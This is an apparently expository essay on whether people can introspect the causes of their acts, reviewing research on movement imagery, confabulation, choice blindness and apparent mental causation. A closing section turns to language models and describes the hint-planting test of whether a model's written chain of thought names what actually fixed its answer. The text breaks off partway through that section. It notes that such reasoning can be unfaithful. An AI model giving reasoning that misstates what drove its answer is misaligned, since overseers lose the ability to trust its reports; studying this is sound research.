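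The evidence is still thin. Seven people is a very small group, and a clear drop in one group with no clear drop in another doesn't establish that the groups differ. Keogh and Pearson did not report testing that difference directly. They also sorted the students by the rivalry test rather than by what they said about their images, although in related work people's ratings of an image predicted its effect on rivalry.

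The task also limits what we can conclude about action. An image of the stripes would help a student decide which answer was right, but pressing a key doesn't require one. The result therefore concerns how people select an act and doesn't show what starts or steers it.

### Moving without feeling the movement

James allowed that the idea of a movement could be a memory of how it felt, so people who have lost the feeling in a limb seem to be a good test of his theory.

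In 1917 the American psychologist Karl Lashley described a man whose gunshot wound to the spine had left him unable to feel the movements of one leg. When Lashley moved the man's knee, the man could not tell where the leg had gone. Yet he could bend or straighten it by a requested distance, without looking, about as accurately as someone with normal feeling. He can't have relied on feeling in the leg to stop at the right place, so something must have set the length of the movement in advance.

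Later patients had more trouble. John Rothwell and his colleagues reported in 1982 on a man whose hands had lost almost all feeling because of nerve damage. With his eyes closed, he could touch his thumb to each finger in turn and draw shapes in the air. But he could not hold a steady force for long without looking, and he could not do everyday tasks such as writing and fastening buttons. He could still drive his old car, but he could not learn to drive the new one he bought.

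Ian Waterman, an Englishman, lost his senses of touch and position below the neck at 19, after an infection. He eventually learned to walk again by watching his body and thinking about each movement, and he could fall over if the lights went out. Together, these cases suggest that feeling matters more for steering a movement, and for learning a new one, than for selecting and starting a familiar one.

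Animal experiments support the same conclusion. Greenwald describes Edward Taub and A. J. Berman's work on monkeys that had lost all sensation from both forelimbs. Even blindfolded, the monkeys could use those limbs for various purposes, and the researchers could not identify any sense guiding the movements. Taub and Berman suggested that the brain keeps track of its own commands before they reach the muscles.

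This looks like the feeling of command that Wundt believed in and James rejected, but the brain could keep a record of its commands without the animal or person experiencing anything.

None of these cases refutes James, however. Lashley's patient had felt his leg move for years before he was shot, so he may still have been able to imagine the feeling, and the image may have set the length of the movement. The cases do count against the idea that each step in a series of movements can't begin until the person has felt the step before.

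Greenwald calls that idea serial chaining. On this view, a pianist who has learned a melody from a score can keep playing it without the score because the sound and feel of each note bring on the next. He thinks serial chaining reasonably explains some moderately practised skills, but not all skilled movement. The monkeys managed without the feedback, and there may not be time for it in very fast sequences.

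### Correcting a movement without noticing

People with normal feeling can also be wrong about what their hands are doing. Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod showed this in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor Performance in Normal Subjects* (1998). They asked people to draw a straight line to a target directly ahead. The apparatus hid the hand, and people saw only a computer display of the line.

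On some trials the computer tilted the line up to 10 degrees to one side. If it tilted the line 10 degrees to the right, the hand had to veer about 10 degrees to the left for the line to reach the target. People made this correction well. Afterwards, the experimenters asked which way the hand had gone. People mostly gave a direction close to that of the line on the screen, and badly underestimated how far the hand had veered.

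The participants could feel their hands move, and that feeling carried information about the true path, but their reports followed what they saw. Someone who says "I felt my hand go straight ahead" may be sincere but wrong about a movement that ended a second ago. There is no obvious reason why an image of how the hand is about to feel should be easier to report accurately.

In a later experiment by Andrea Slachevsky, Jeannerod and others, however, the distortion grew gradually, and healthy people noticed that something was wrong when it reached about 14 degrees on average. People in the original experiment also knew that they were drawing a line to a target, even though they were wrong about how their hand was doing it. An introspective report might therefore be more trustworthy about the selection of an act than about how the movement is guided.

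Many psychologists have supposed that a person corrects a movement by comparing it with an image of how it ought to look or feel. Greenwald argues that such an image is often unnecessary. Someone pointing at a target can see how far off they are, and someone singing along with a teacher can hear the difference between the two voices. With practice, each kind of error triggers its own correction, so the person never has to consult an image of the right result.

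Greenwald thinks a musician playing alone needs some internal standard because there is no teacher to match. Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants could see both the target and the line, so, like a singer with a teacher, they could have made every correction without an image. Even when people have images while steering a movement, the steering may depend on what they can see and hear.

### Greenwald's version of the theory

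Corrections happen after a movement has begun, but James's theory was mainly about what comes before. Greenwald did more than anyone to revive laboratory research on that part of the theory. He thought psychologists had dropped it for poor reasons, and he was amused that Thorndike, a pioneer of experiments, had argued against it with analogies, introspection and an opinion poll of members of the American Psychological Association.

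Greenwald kept James's word "image" but used it to mean a hidden process in the nervous system that represents the sensory feedback from a response. A person could have such an image without experiencing anything, so the theory no longer depended on observers agreeing about their introspections.

His account of how the image gains control is close to James's. Suppose someone repeatedly presses a key when a light comes on, and the key produces a tone. After enough repetitions, the light calls up a representation of the tone. Because this representation now arises before the press, the press becomes associated with it. Anything that calls up the representation then tends to bring about the press.

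Greenwald described a two-phase test. People first practise a response that has a distinctive effect. The experimenter then presents all or part of that effect as a signal to respond. If the theory is right, people should make the response that produced that effect faster or more accurately than people for whom the response and effect were never paired.

People normally take the effect of an action as a sign that the action is over, so presenting the effect might stop the response instead of starting it. Greenwald answered this objection by saying that an artificial effect is only part of the real effect. Someone who hears a recording of their own voice doesn't think they are speaking, because the feeling in the mouth and throat is missing.

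He also saw support for James in the work of the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who asked young children to squeeze a rubber bulb in response to signals. Between about ages three and five, children could use their own speech to start a squeeze but not to prevent one. A child who said "squeeze" at one signal and "don't squeeze" at another was likely to squeeze both times, and did better when asked to keep quiet at the second signal. By age five, children could use the words to keep themselves from squeezing.

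James held that the idea of a movement tends to produce it unless another idea prevents it, and the younger children seem to have had the idea without being able to block its effect. But Greenwald admitted that Luria would probably have rejected this interpretation. The effort of speaking might also have carried over to the hand, whatever the word meant. Still, the experiment shows that a person's words can contribute to an act even when their meaning opposes it.

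### Using an effect as a signal

In 2001, Birgit Elsner and Bernhard Hommel published an experiment that followed Greenwald's two-phase plan. In the first phase, as Kiesel and Hoffmann (2004) describe it, people pressed a left or a right key. One key always produced a low tone and the other a high tone, but the tones were irrelevant to the task. In the second phase, people heard a tone before each key press. Some had to press a particular key for each tone, and others could press whichever key they liked.

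People responded faster when they had to answer a tone by pressing the key that had previously produced it. They also chose that key more often when the choice was free. A tone that had been only the result of an act could therefore influence which act a person chose.

This is what Greenwald predicted, but it doesn't show that people normally act by anticipating effects. The experimenter supplied the tone, and without it people might not have represented a tone. They may also have noticed which key went with which tone. Someone who hears a high tone and thinks "that was the right-hand key" has a reason to press it even if ideo-motor theory is false.

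### Effects that have not happened yet

Paelecke and Kunde (2007) distinguish experiments like this one from those in which the effect occurs only after the response. In the second kind, the effect can influence the response only if the person anticipates it.

Wilfried Kunde published the best-known examples in 2001. In one experiment, pressing a key lit a lamp on the same side as the key or on a different side. People started to press sooner when the lamp was going to light on the same side. In another, people pressed a key gently or hard, and the press produced a quiet or a loud tone. Kunde, Koch and Hoffmann (2004) report that people began a press sooner when its force matched the loudness of the tone that followed.

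The lamp was still dark when the person began to move, so its light can't have delayed the movement. Some trace of earlier trials must have prepared the person for the light, and that trace is an anticipation in at least a minimal sense.

Kunde also found the effect when no signal was tied to a particular response, so it could not have arisen there from a meaning the signal had acquired. With fixed pairings, that would be possible. If a green square always calls for a left press, and a left press always lights the right-hand lamp, the green square might itself come to mean "right" and interfere with the left press.

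Another possibility is that people who keep getting mismatched effects become irritated and generally hesitant, but an experiment by Kunde (2003) makes this less likely. People made short or long key presses, which produced short or long effects. When the effect was going to be long, they started the press later but held the key down for less time. General hesitation might explain the later start but doesn't easily explain the shorter press.

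Kunde also told people in advance which response to make, and the match between press and effect still mattered. They had already selected the response, so anticipating the effect must have influenced something later, such as starting the movement. James had treated selecting and starting as separate questions, and these experiments suggest that anticipated effects play a part in both.

The anticipated effects may even be part of how people represent the response. *Disentangling stimulus and response compatibility as potential sources of backward crosstalk* describes an experiment in which people made two responses in quick succession. People usually make the first response faster if the second will be on the same side. This advantage disappeared when the second response lit a lamp on the opposite side, so people may have represented the side of that response partly by the lamp and not only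 by the hand.

Pfister and Kunde (2013) asked whether the lamp has to match the hand's location or the side of the body the hand belongs to. These are normally the same, but crossing the hands separates them. They argue that the match is between sensed effects on the body and sensed effects outside it. In James's terms, a remote effect can help or hinder a movement depending on how well it agrees with the resident effects.

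### Repeating the experiments

Researchers have become more cautious about this work since 2020. In *Perception and action as viewed from the Theory of Event Coding*, Janczyk, Giesen and colleagues (2022) point out that many of the field's most notable results came from samples that are small by today's standards.

The most recent difficulty concerns generalisation. If pressing a key has always produced one picture, a similar picture ought to encourage the same press, at least a little. Everyday action seems to need such generalisation, because nobody writes "Peter" in exactly the same way twice. For this reason, Greenwald expected response images to be somewhat abstract, so that one image could stand for a class of responses.

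An earlier study had reported that learning extends to effects similar to the practised ones. Ahrens, Liesefeld and colleagues (2026), in *An attempt to replicate action-effect learning and its generalization without stimulus-stimulus learning*, tried to confirm this in three experiments. In the first two, which changed the original method, they found no sign that people had linked the actions with their effects, even for practised effects. In the third, which followed the original closely, people learned the links, but the learning did not extend to similar effects.

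These failures don't undermine Kunde's results, which come from the other design. But they suggest that a learned effect evokes an action less strongly than the textbook account implies, and that small changes in method can eliminate this influence. If the links between actions and their effects are that specific, they may explain key presses in a laboratory better than actions elsewhere.

Other researchers have asked whether people need to experience an effect at all. In *Unintentional response priming from verbal action–effect instructions*, a 2022 study, people memorised a sentence linking a key press with a change in the screen's colour. James thought the idea of a movement had to come from having made it, so an effect of the sentence alone would have surprised him, at least where the colour is concerned. In the first experiment the colour affected people's errors but not their speed,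 and the researchers judged that experiment too small to rely on.

### Anticipation and experience

Suppose a person in Kunde's experiment is slow to press the left key because the right-hand lamp is about to light. The person may have pictured the lamp, thought "right" in words, or had nothing in mind except pressing the key. The delay could be the same in each case, so we can't tell from the reaction time which one occurred.

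When Greenwald writes that an image initiates a movement, he means a process that represents feedback. The reaction times support the existence of some such process. They confirm something closer to the view of Bach and colleagues, for whom the images that control movement can stay below awareness, than to James's introspections. A reader who takes "image" in its ordinary sense will wrongly think that the experiments have confirmed those introspections.

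These experiments also haven't shown that the anticipation is unconscious. Nobody asked the participants about imagery, so they might have had faint images of the lamp without reporting them. Harrison and Ziessler (2016) consider it well established that representations of effects become active while people plan an action, but say that the exact function of these representations is still under discussion. That uncertainty is a reason to be careful about saying what the anticipation feels like.

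Experimenters could use Kunde's method with people who report no imagery in any of the senses. If the lamp's position affected them as much as it affects other people, the anticipation would not depend on an image that a person can report. If it affected them less, images might contribute to the anticipation in everyone else, though the two groups could differ in other ways too.

Downey's result suggests also making the task harder. An unconscious anticipation may be enough for pressing a familiar key, and a person may need an image only when something disturbs the usual movement. A comparison that used only easy key presses would miss this, just as watching Downey's writer on an ordinary day would not have shown that the images could come to guide the writing.

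## Experiments in which people explain acts whose cause is known

Other people usually can't check a person's explanation of their own act, because they don't know what led to it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by supplying a cause themselves. They change something that affects what people do, confirm the effect by comparing people exposed to the change with people who weren't, and then ask the participants why they acted as they did. A sincere but false answer is called a confabulation.

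Thorndike's inkblots were an early experiment of this kind. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gathered many more and added several of their own. They concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. Most of the acts were choices, such as picking the best pair of stockings, so the results are better evidence about what determines which act a person chooses than about what starts or guides the act.

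### Stockings and swinging cords

Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

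The stockings did not differ in knit, but a shopper who handled them from left to right may have felt that the last pair was slightly smoother and chosen it for that reason. A shopper who said "it felt smoothest" would then be right about the experience and wrong only in attributing it to the stocking. Nisbett and Wilson were not sure why position mattered, but they suspected that people carry over a habit of looking at everything before they choose. They also admitted that some people may have denied that position affected them to avoid looking silly.

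They also discussed an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a cluttered room and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging and catch it while holding the other, and most people could not think of it. After several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. People then typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

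Fewer than a third of Maier's subjects mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questioning. Maier had found that another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, did not help. When he showed some subjects this hint before the moving cord, all of them said that the twirling weight had helped and the moving cord had not. Nisbett and Wilson therefore doubted that even the people who correctly named the moving cord had observed its effect on their thinking.

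One of Maier's subjects, a psychology professor, reported thinking of swinging across a river and picturing monkeys swinging from trees, and said the complete solution appeared at the same moment as the monkeys. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that this image occurred and may even have helped with the last steps. They denied only that the image was the process that solved the problem.

The professor's account left out something important, the cord that Maier had moved. But the moving cord could have brought the monkeys to mind, and the monkeys could then have suggested the pendulum. Maier knew that the hint had started the professor's thinking, but not what happened between the hint and the solution. To find out whether the monkeys mattered, he would have had to move the cord and somehow prevent the image of the monkeys.

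In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. The pair "ocean" and "moon", for example, was meant to prompt the answer Tide. Across eight such pairs, memorising the pair doubled the frequency of the intended answer, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

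Some of these explanations were probably true, even though they look like confabulations. If 10% of students give the intended answer without the word pair and 20% give it with the pair, then about half of the students who gave it after memorising the pair would have given it anyway. A student who said "my mother uses Tide" might have been in either half, so the experimenters could not tell what had produced that student's answer, even though they knew what had changed the group's answers.

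### Guessing from common beliefs

People who don't know why they acted usually offer a reason anyway. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that they infer it from beliefs about what generally causes what, much as they would infer someone else's reason. Asked why they enjoyed a party, people might say that they liked the guests. On this account, they reached that answer by asking themselves why people enjoy parties, rather than by looking back at how their enjoyment arose. They may also have checked that no one they strongly disliked was there.

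Some of these beliefs are explicit rules, like stopping because the light is red. People absorb other beliefs from their culture without noticing, or form them by seeing that two things tend to go together. When they have no suitable belief, they may settle for a cause that resembles its effect. For example, a twirling weight seems a good reason for thinking of a weight on a cord, and worry a good reason for lying awake.

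If the proposal is right, someone who wasn't there should be able to guess the same reasons. Bibb Latané and John Darley had found that people are less likely to help a person in trouble when others are present. Their participants insisted that the presence of others had made no difference. Latané and Darley also described the experiments to people who had not taken part, and they too said it would make no difference.

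Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran a more detailed test, in which women read a job application from a woman who wanted to be a crisis counsellor. Versions of the application differed in whether she was attractive, had excellent academic results, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident. Some participants also expected to meet her. Participants rated how much they liked her and how sympathetic, flexible and intelligent she seemed, and then said how each of the five factors had affected each rating. Other people, the observers, said how they thought such factors would affect their judgments, without seeing an application.

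Nisbett and Wilson compared the answers using correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they show no such tendency.

| Judgment | Participants' reports compared with the real effects | Participants' reports compared with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
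| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The participants were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows that academic results are supposed to count, and the observers were just as accurate about it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report doesn't show that someone is aware of a cause unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess from a general description.

This is a good standard, but a person who fails to meet it wasn't necessarily guessing. A witness to a burglary and someone who suspects the usual burglar may name the same man. The similarity is stronger evidence of guessing when participants and observers are wrong in the same way, as they were about liking. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objected that the comparison with observers confuses different explanations, and argued that participants may have been responding to cues about what the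 experimenter expected.

Jeannerod's participants misreported the path of their own hands. Frith (2014), in *Action agency and responsibility*, cited this as evidence that people don't realise how little they know about their actions and so readily make up stories about them. He added that instructions and discussion with other people can change these stories. If so, people may agree about the causes of their behaviour because they have learned the same explanations, whether or not those explanations are correct.

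### What the averages can hide

In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the experiments used the wrong statistical tests. When Smith and Miller reanalysed the data on the job applicant, they found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

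The correlations in the table use averages for whole groups. Suppose spilling coffee made half the participants like the applicant more, because she seemed human, and the other half like her less by the same amount. The average effect would be zero. Even if every participant correctly reported how the spill had affected their own opinion, comparing averages could not reveal it. To test whether people know what influenced them, we need to check whether people who were influenced more also report more influence.

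The experiment also had only five factors, so each correlation was calculated from five pairs of averages. With so few pairs, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.9, so it is weak evidence that participants knew nothing about why they found the applicant sympathetic.

The question was also hard to answer because a woman who read about the spilled coffee never rated the same applicant without it. To say how much the coffee had mattered, she had to work out what she would have thought of the applicant if the application hadn't mentioned it. Even if she remembered everything that went through her mind, she could still have got this wrong.

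Nisbett and Wilson said they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. But many of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and others had effects they hadn't expected. These wrong predictions make their collection less biased than it might have been, but it still can't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in everyday life.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

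Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to detect when individuals give false reasons for a choice. An experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the person to explain the choice. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen.

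People noticed only 46 of 354 switches at the time, or 13%. The total was no more than 26% even when the researchers included switches that people picked out later, after hearing about the trick. People did no better when the two faces were less alike. Among those who noticed none of the switches, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had tried such a trick on them. The researchers call this failure "choice blindness".

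Most people went on to explain a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those for photographs that had not been switched. Some explanations mentioned features that only the face the person had not chosen had. In one of the paper's illustrations, a person who had chosen a blonde woman gives dark hair as the reason. Dark hair can't have been the reason for choosing a blonde woman, so this explanation is false whatever the real reason was.

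Other explanations fitted only the original face. A person holding a photograph of a solemn woman might explain the choice by saying that the woman was smiling. The person evidently remembered something of the original choice, but not enough to notice the switch. Many explanations, such as "she has a nice face", were too general to classify because they could apply to either woman.

Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that confabulation is normal and true reports are the exception, but their results don't establish this. If false explanations sound just like ordinary ones, we can't use a person's confidence to tell which are true, but it doesn't follow that most explanations are false. The researchers also didn't find out why people had preferred the faces they originally chose, so they couldn't say how many of the explanations for unswitched faces were correct.

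The same laboratory later switched samples of jam and tea after people had tasted or smelled them. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented choice blindness as the experimental programme that Nisbett and Wilson's much-cited paper had failed to inspire.

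People do respond to some mismatches, however. In *The right face at the wrong place* (2024), by Vogel, Hall and colleagues, people sometimes got the face they wanted after what seemed to be the wrong movement, and they rejected it with great confidence. People may therefore judge whether they got what they chose partly by whether their movement seemed to go as planned. In the original card trick, the person had pointed to the correct side, so the movement seemed right.

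### What a guided interview recovered

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) suspected that people had failed partly because nobody had helped them remember. They repeated the card trick with 30 students. After some choices, the experimenter asked for reasons as before. But after one of the switched choices, the experimenter handed over the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before letting them see it.

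The interviewer asked students to return to the moment when they first saw the two faces and describe what happened next. If a student mentioned looking at the eyes, the interviewer might ask whether they saw only the eyes or the whole face. The questions were supposed to direct attention without suggesting an answer. The interviewer never asked "why?", because people tend to answer that question with justifications.

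Students eventually detected 20 of 25 switches after these interviews, compared with 16 of 48 without them. These totals include some uncertain detections, such as when a student picked out the switched photograph along with others that had not been switched. If we count only cases in which the student reacted at once or clearly identified the photograph around the time the experimenter revealed the trick, the difference is still large, at 17 of 25 against 9 of 48.

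The interviewer knew which photographs were switched. Petitmengin and colleagues considered this acceptable because the interviewer avoided describing the faces and anyone could check the transcripts. But an interviewer who knows about a switch might work harder to make sure a student remembers the original face. When interviewed, students also spent far longer thinking about their choices, and they rehearsed the chosen face before seeing the wrong one. Without an interview, they had the wrong face in front of them while trying to explain their choice.

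The result shows that people can often remember a choice better than the original experiment suggests, but not that they can find out why they made it. Someone may remember a face perfectly and not know why they liked it. The interviews produced longer accounts, averaging 2,900 words against 208, and some of them described mental images. One student kept the first face in mind and laid it over the second like a tracing. Another imagined how the woman would react to a greeting. The students may have described these images accurately, but detecting a switched card doesn't show whether the images influenced their choices.

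### Acts prompted in the silent hemisphere

Some striking confabulations come from people whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. The left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people, receives what a person sees to the right of the point they are looking at, and the right hemisphere receives what they see to the left. After the operation, an experimenter can show a picture to only one hemisphere.

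Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S. in the 1970s. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked about his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

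The experimenters knew that the snow had prompted the choice of the shovel, but the hemisphere that answered had not seen the snow. It had seen the claw and could now see the shovel, so it connected the two. In another experiment, a patient stood up and began to leave after his right hemisphere received an instruction to walk. When asked why, he said he was going to get a drink.

The split-brain patients gave plausible causes in place of the real one, as Nisbett and Wilson's proposal predicts. However, surgery had cut the speaking hemisphere off from the real cause, whereas most people's hemispheres can exchange information. The cases show how readily a person may produce a reason without access to the real one, but not how often people who haven't had the operation lack that access.

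"Why did you do that?" also prompts people to guess. P.S. may have been working out the best explanation for his behaviour, without claiming to remember a decision about a shed. An experimenter may be unable to tell a confident guess from a false memory without asking how the person arrived at the answer.

### A thought placed before a movement

In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley applied this approach to the feeling of having caused one's own movement. They argued that people infer that a thought caused an act when the thought comes shortly before the act and fits it, and they are not aware of any other likely cause.

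Wegner and Wheatley illustrate this with a tree on a windless day. You think a certain branch is about to move, and it does. You look away, look back and think of it moving again, and again it does. You would begin to feel that you were moving it. You would not feel this if the branch moved before you thought of it, if a nearby chicken fell over instead, or if you saw a lumberjack pulling on the branch. They think we are in much the same position with our own arms and legs.

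An experiment with 51 students tested the importance of timing. Each student sat opposite a confederate, who was working with the experimenters but posed as another participant. Both rested their fingers on a small board on top of a computer mouse, and together they moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 small toys. Every half-minute or so they stopped, and each rated how much they had intended the stop, from allowing it to happen to intending to make it.

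The student wore headphones and heard occasional words, such as "swan", which the experimenters described as a mild distraction. The confederate heard instructions, which on four trials were to stop the cursor on a particular toy at a particular moment. The student heard the name of that toy 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

The confederate forced every stop, but students rated their own intention higher when they heard the word "swan" 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or just afterwards. Thinking of the swan shortly before the stop therefore made them more inclined to feel that they had meant to stop there.

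The students' fingers were on the board, though, and were helping to move it. They may have been wrong about how much they contributed to a joint movement, which is an easier mistake to make than feeling responsible for a movement they had no part in. They may also have looked at the swan when they heard its name, watched the cursor approach, and gone along with the stop more willingly. The experiment shows that a prior thought can increase the feeling of having intended something, but not that this feeling always comes from an inference or that thoughts never cause movements.

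People can also make the opposite mistake and attribute their own acts to someone else. Wegner and Wheatley describe experiments in which students rested their hands under a confederate's fingers and tried to sense the answers the confederate wanted to give to simple yes-or-no questions. The confederate could not hear the questions. The students pressed the correct key 87% of the time, but gave the confederate 37% of the credit for the answers. They felt less responsible for what their own hands had done because the confederate was another apparent cause.

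In the study closest to an ordinary voluntary movement, people chose whether to move their left or right index finger while a magnetic pulse stimulated the part of the brain that controls movement. They tended to move the finger on the opposite side from the stimulation, especially when they responded quickly, yet felt they were choosing freely. As Wegner and Wheatley point out, the researchers gave few details of how they asked about this feeling, so the study is suggestive at best.

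A related effect occurs with events outside the body. In *Everyday Magical Powers*, Pronin, Wegner and colleagues had people take part in a supposed voodoo curse. Participants were more likely to believe they had harmed the victim if the experimenters had first led them to think evil thoughts about that person. Spectators were more likely to feel they had helped a basketball player succeed if they had first thought positively about his shots. A thought that matches a later event can evidently seem to have caused it, even when it had no physical way to do so.

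Wegner and Wheatley include mental images among the thoughts that people take to be causes. An image of an act or its result meets all their conditions particularly well. When someone pictures a finger bending and then bends it, the image comes at the right time and depicts exactly what happened. The person does not experience the nerve signals to the muscles, so no rival explanation comes to mind. The image will seem to have caused the movement even if separate brain processes produced them.

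James may therefore have felt that the inner sound of a word set his hand writing whether or not it did, so his feeling isn't evidence either way. If an image comes shortly before an act and resembles it, we should expect the image to feel like the act's cause even if it played no part in producing the act.

This goes beyond Wegner and Wheatley's result, because they played words to people and did not control what those people pictured. An experimenter could test it by having people picture a movement just before a machine or another person produced it. If people felt more responsible for the movement when it matched what they had pictured, the feeling of causation would be a poor guide to what images cause.

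Wegner and Wheatley also offer an answer to part of Thorndike's puzzle about sneezing. A person may think "I'm going to sneeze" just before sneezing, yet not feel that the thought caused the sneeze. Wegner and Wheatley suggest that this is because people have learned that sneezes usually happen without such thoughts. This would explain why the idea of a sneeze does not *seem* powerful, but not why the idea of bending a finger should actually have any more power.

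### Causes that people can report

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that researchers had been asking for reports at the wrong time and in the wrong way. People who say aloud what they are thinking while they do a task can report what they are attending to at that moment, without having to remember it later or explain how it affected them. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 might say "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two". Ericsson and Simon expected such reports to be much more reliable than answers to "how did you do that?", especially if the answer depends on something the person never noticed.

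Nisbett and Wilson could accept most of this. They agreed that people often know the intermediate results of their thinking, and admitted that their experiments had not tested trained people or people reporting on a process as it happened. They would say that "sixty" and "forty-two" are results, and the person still can't report how those numbers came to mind.

Reported intermediate results can be strong evidence of what caused an answer. Suppose a person doing mental arithmetic says "sixty, forty-eight, a hundred and eight", and the forty-eight is a mistake. The final answer is wrong by the same amount, so the reported step almost certainly contributed to it. Reports of images before a movement seldom pass this kind of test. Woodworth's subjects often had inaccurate images but made the right movement.

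Thinking aloud is less useful for a movement that begins a fraction of a second after the image, because people cannot speak that fast. They have to report the image afterwards, when they may have forgotten or reconstructed what happened. Psychologists who checked retrospective accounts of several laboratory tasks found substantial forgetting or invention for every task.

People also know something about what matters to them when they choose. Nisbett and Wilson discussed earlier studies in which clinical psychologists diagnosed patients or stockbrokers assessed shares, then said how much weight they had given each piece of information. Their answers differed seriously from the weights researchers calculated from their judgments, but almost every study found at least some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson argued that these experts had learned rules for making such judgments and might have been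 reciting them. They proposed asking the experts for their weights beforehand, or asking them to guess a colleague's, to see whether reports made after the judgments were any more accurate.

Adam Morris and colleagues compared people's stated and calculated weights in a 2025 study and found that the stated ones were substantially accurate. The principle is easy to see with an invented example about renting a flat. Suppose each flat has a score for cheapness (*c*), size (*s*) and closeness to work (*p*). A simple model gives each flat the value

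*V* = *w*₁*c* + *w*₂*s* + *w*₃*p*

and predicts that the person will usually choose the flat with the higher value. A researcher finds the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ that best predict many of a person's choices, then compares them with what the person says. If someone claims to care mostly about rent but keeps choosing expensive flats near work, the calculated weights will reveal the discrepancy.

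The accuracy Morris and colleagues found makes it hard to argue that people generally don't know the reasons for their choices. It is also harder to explain if everyone recites the same common beliefs, because people care about different things. Still, a person might know from past experience that they dislike commuting without observing how that dislike affected any one decision. The calculated weights also describe a pattern in the choices, so they would be the same whether the person consciously added up the advantages, pictured living in each flat or had a feeling about one of them.

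Taken with the earlier experiments, this suggests that people are fairly good at reporting causes that they noticed at the time and that obviously bear on the act. If a stranger hits you, you will know why you dislike him. People can often say which goal they were pursuing, which rule they were following and which features of an option they care about. They can also report steps in their thinking they were attending to, if they do so promptly.

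People are much worse at reporting the influence of position, order, an unnoticed hint or the presence of others. Nisbett and Wilson add that people probably overlook things that didn't happen, such as the absence of a smile, and tones of voice they have no good words for. People also expect large effects to have large causes, so someone who can't sleep may blame stress rather than an overheated bedroom.

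A mental image is hard to place on either list. A person usually knows that it occurred and what it depicted, and it seems an obvious reason for the act. These features are enough to make people confident that the image caused the act, but Maier's useless twirling weight was just as noticeable and seemed just as relevant.

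## Whether a language model's written reasoning shows what fixed its answer

Many large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write out reasoning before they answer. Researchers can delete a line of this reasoning, falsify a number in it or train a model on reasoning from other problems, and then see what happens to the answers. Nobody can run a comparable experiment on mental imagery, such as replacing the inner sound of a word in a person's mind with a different sound and seeing what the person writes.

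### How a model comes to read its own reasoning

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It runs the text so far through a fixed series of calculations, called a forward pass, to get a probability for every possible next token. It then picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculations on the longer text.

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer is its chain of thought. Asked the price of three pens at 40p and a ruler at 25p, a model might write "3 × 40 = 120" and "120 + 25 = 145" before answering £1.45. The model reads these steps while producing the answer, so they can be a cause of the answer as well as an account of it. An explanation that a person or a model gives after answering can't affect that answer.

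Whether it is a cause depends on the case. If *q* is the question, *r* the reasoning and *a* the answer, the probability that the model writes that reasoning and then gives that answer is

*P*(*r* | *q*) × *P*(*a* | *q*, *r*)

The second term contains *q* as well as *r* because the model can still read the question when it answers. The reasoning helps to fix the answer if this term changes a lot when *r* changes, and has no effect on the answer if the term stays the same for every *r*. The same doubt arose about whether mental images help to determine a voluntary act, but with a language model researchers can change *q* and *r* separately.

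Reasoning that affects the answer can still mislead a reader. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the tokens from the text a person reads in them. Each forward pass is a separate calculation, so the tokens carry intermediate results from one pass to the next. They could do this even if their effect on the next step had little to do with their meaning in English. The text may therefore not be a faithful explanation, which has to name the factors that produced the answer.

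### Planting a hint

A common way to test for faithfulness is to plant a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

The researchers know about one cause of the model's answer because they supplied it, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people. They can also ask the same model the same question with and without the hint, whereas a person would remember being asked before.

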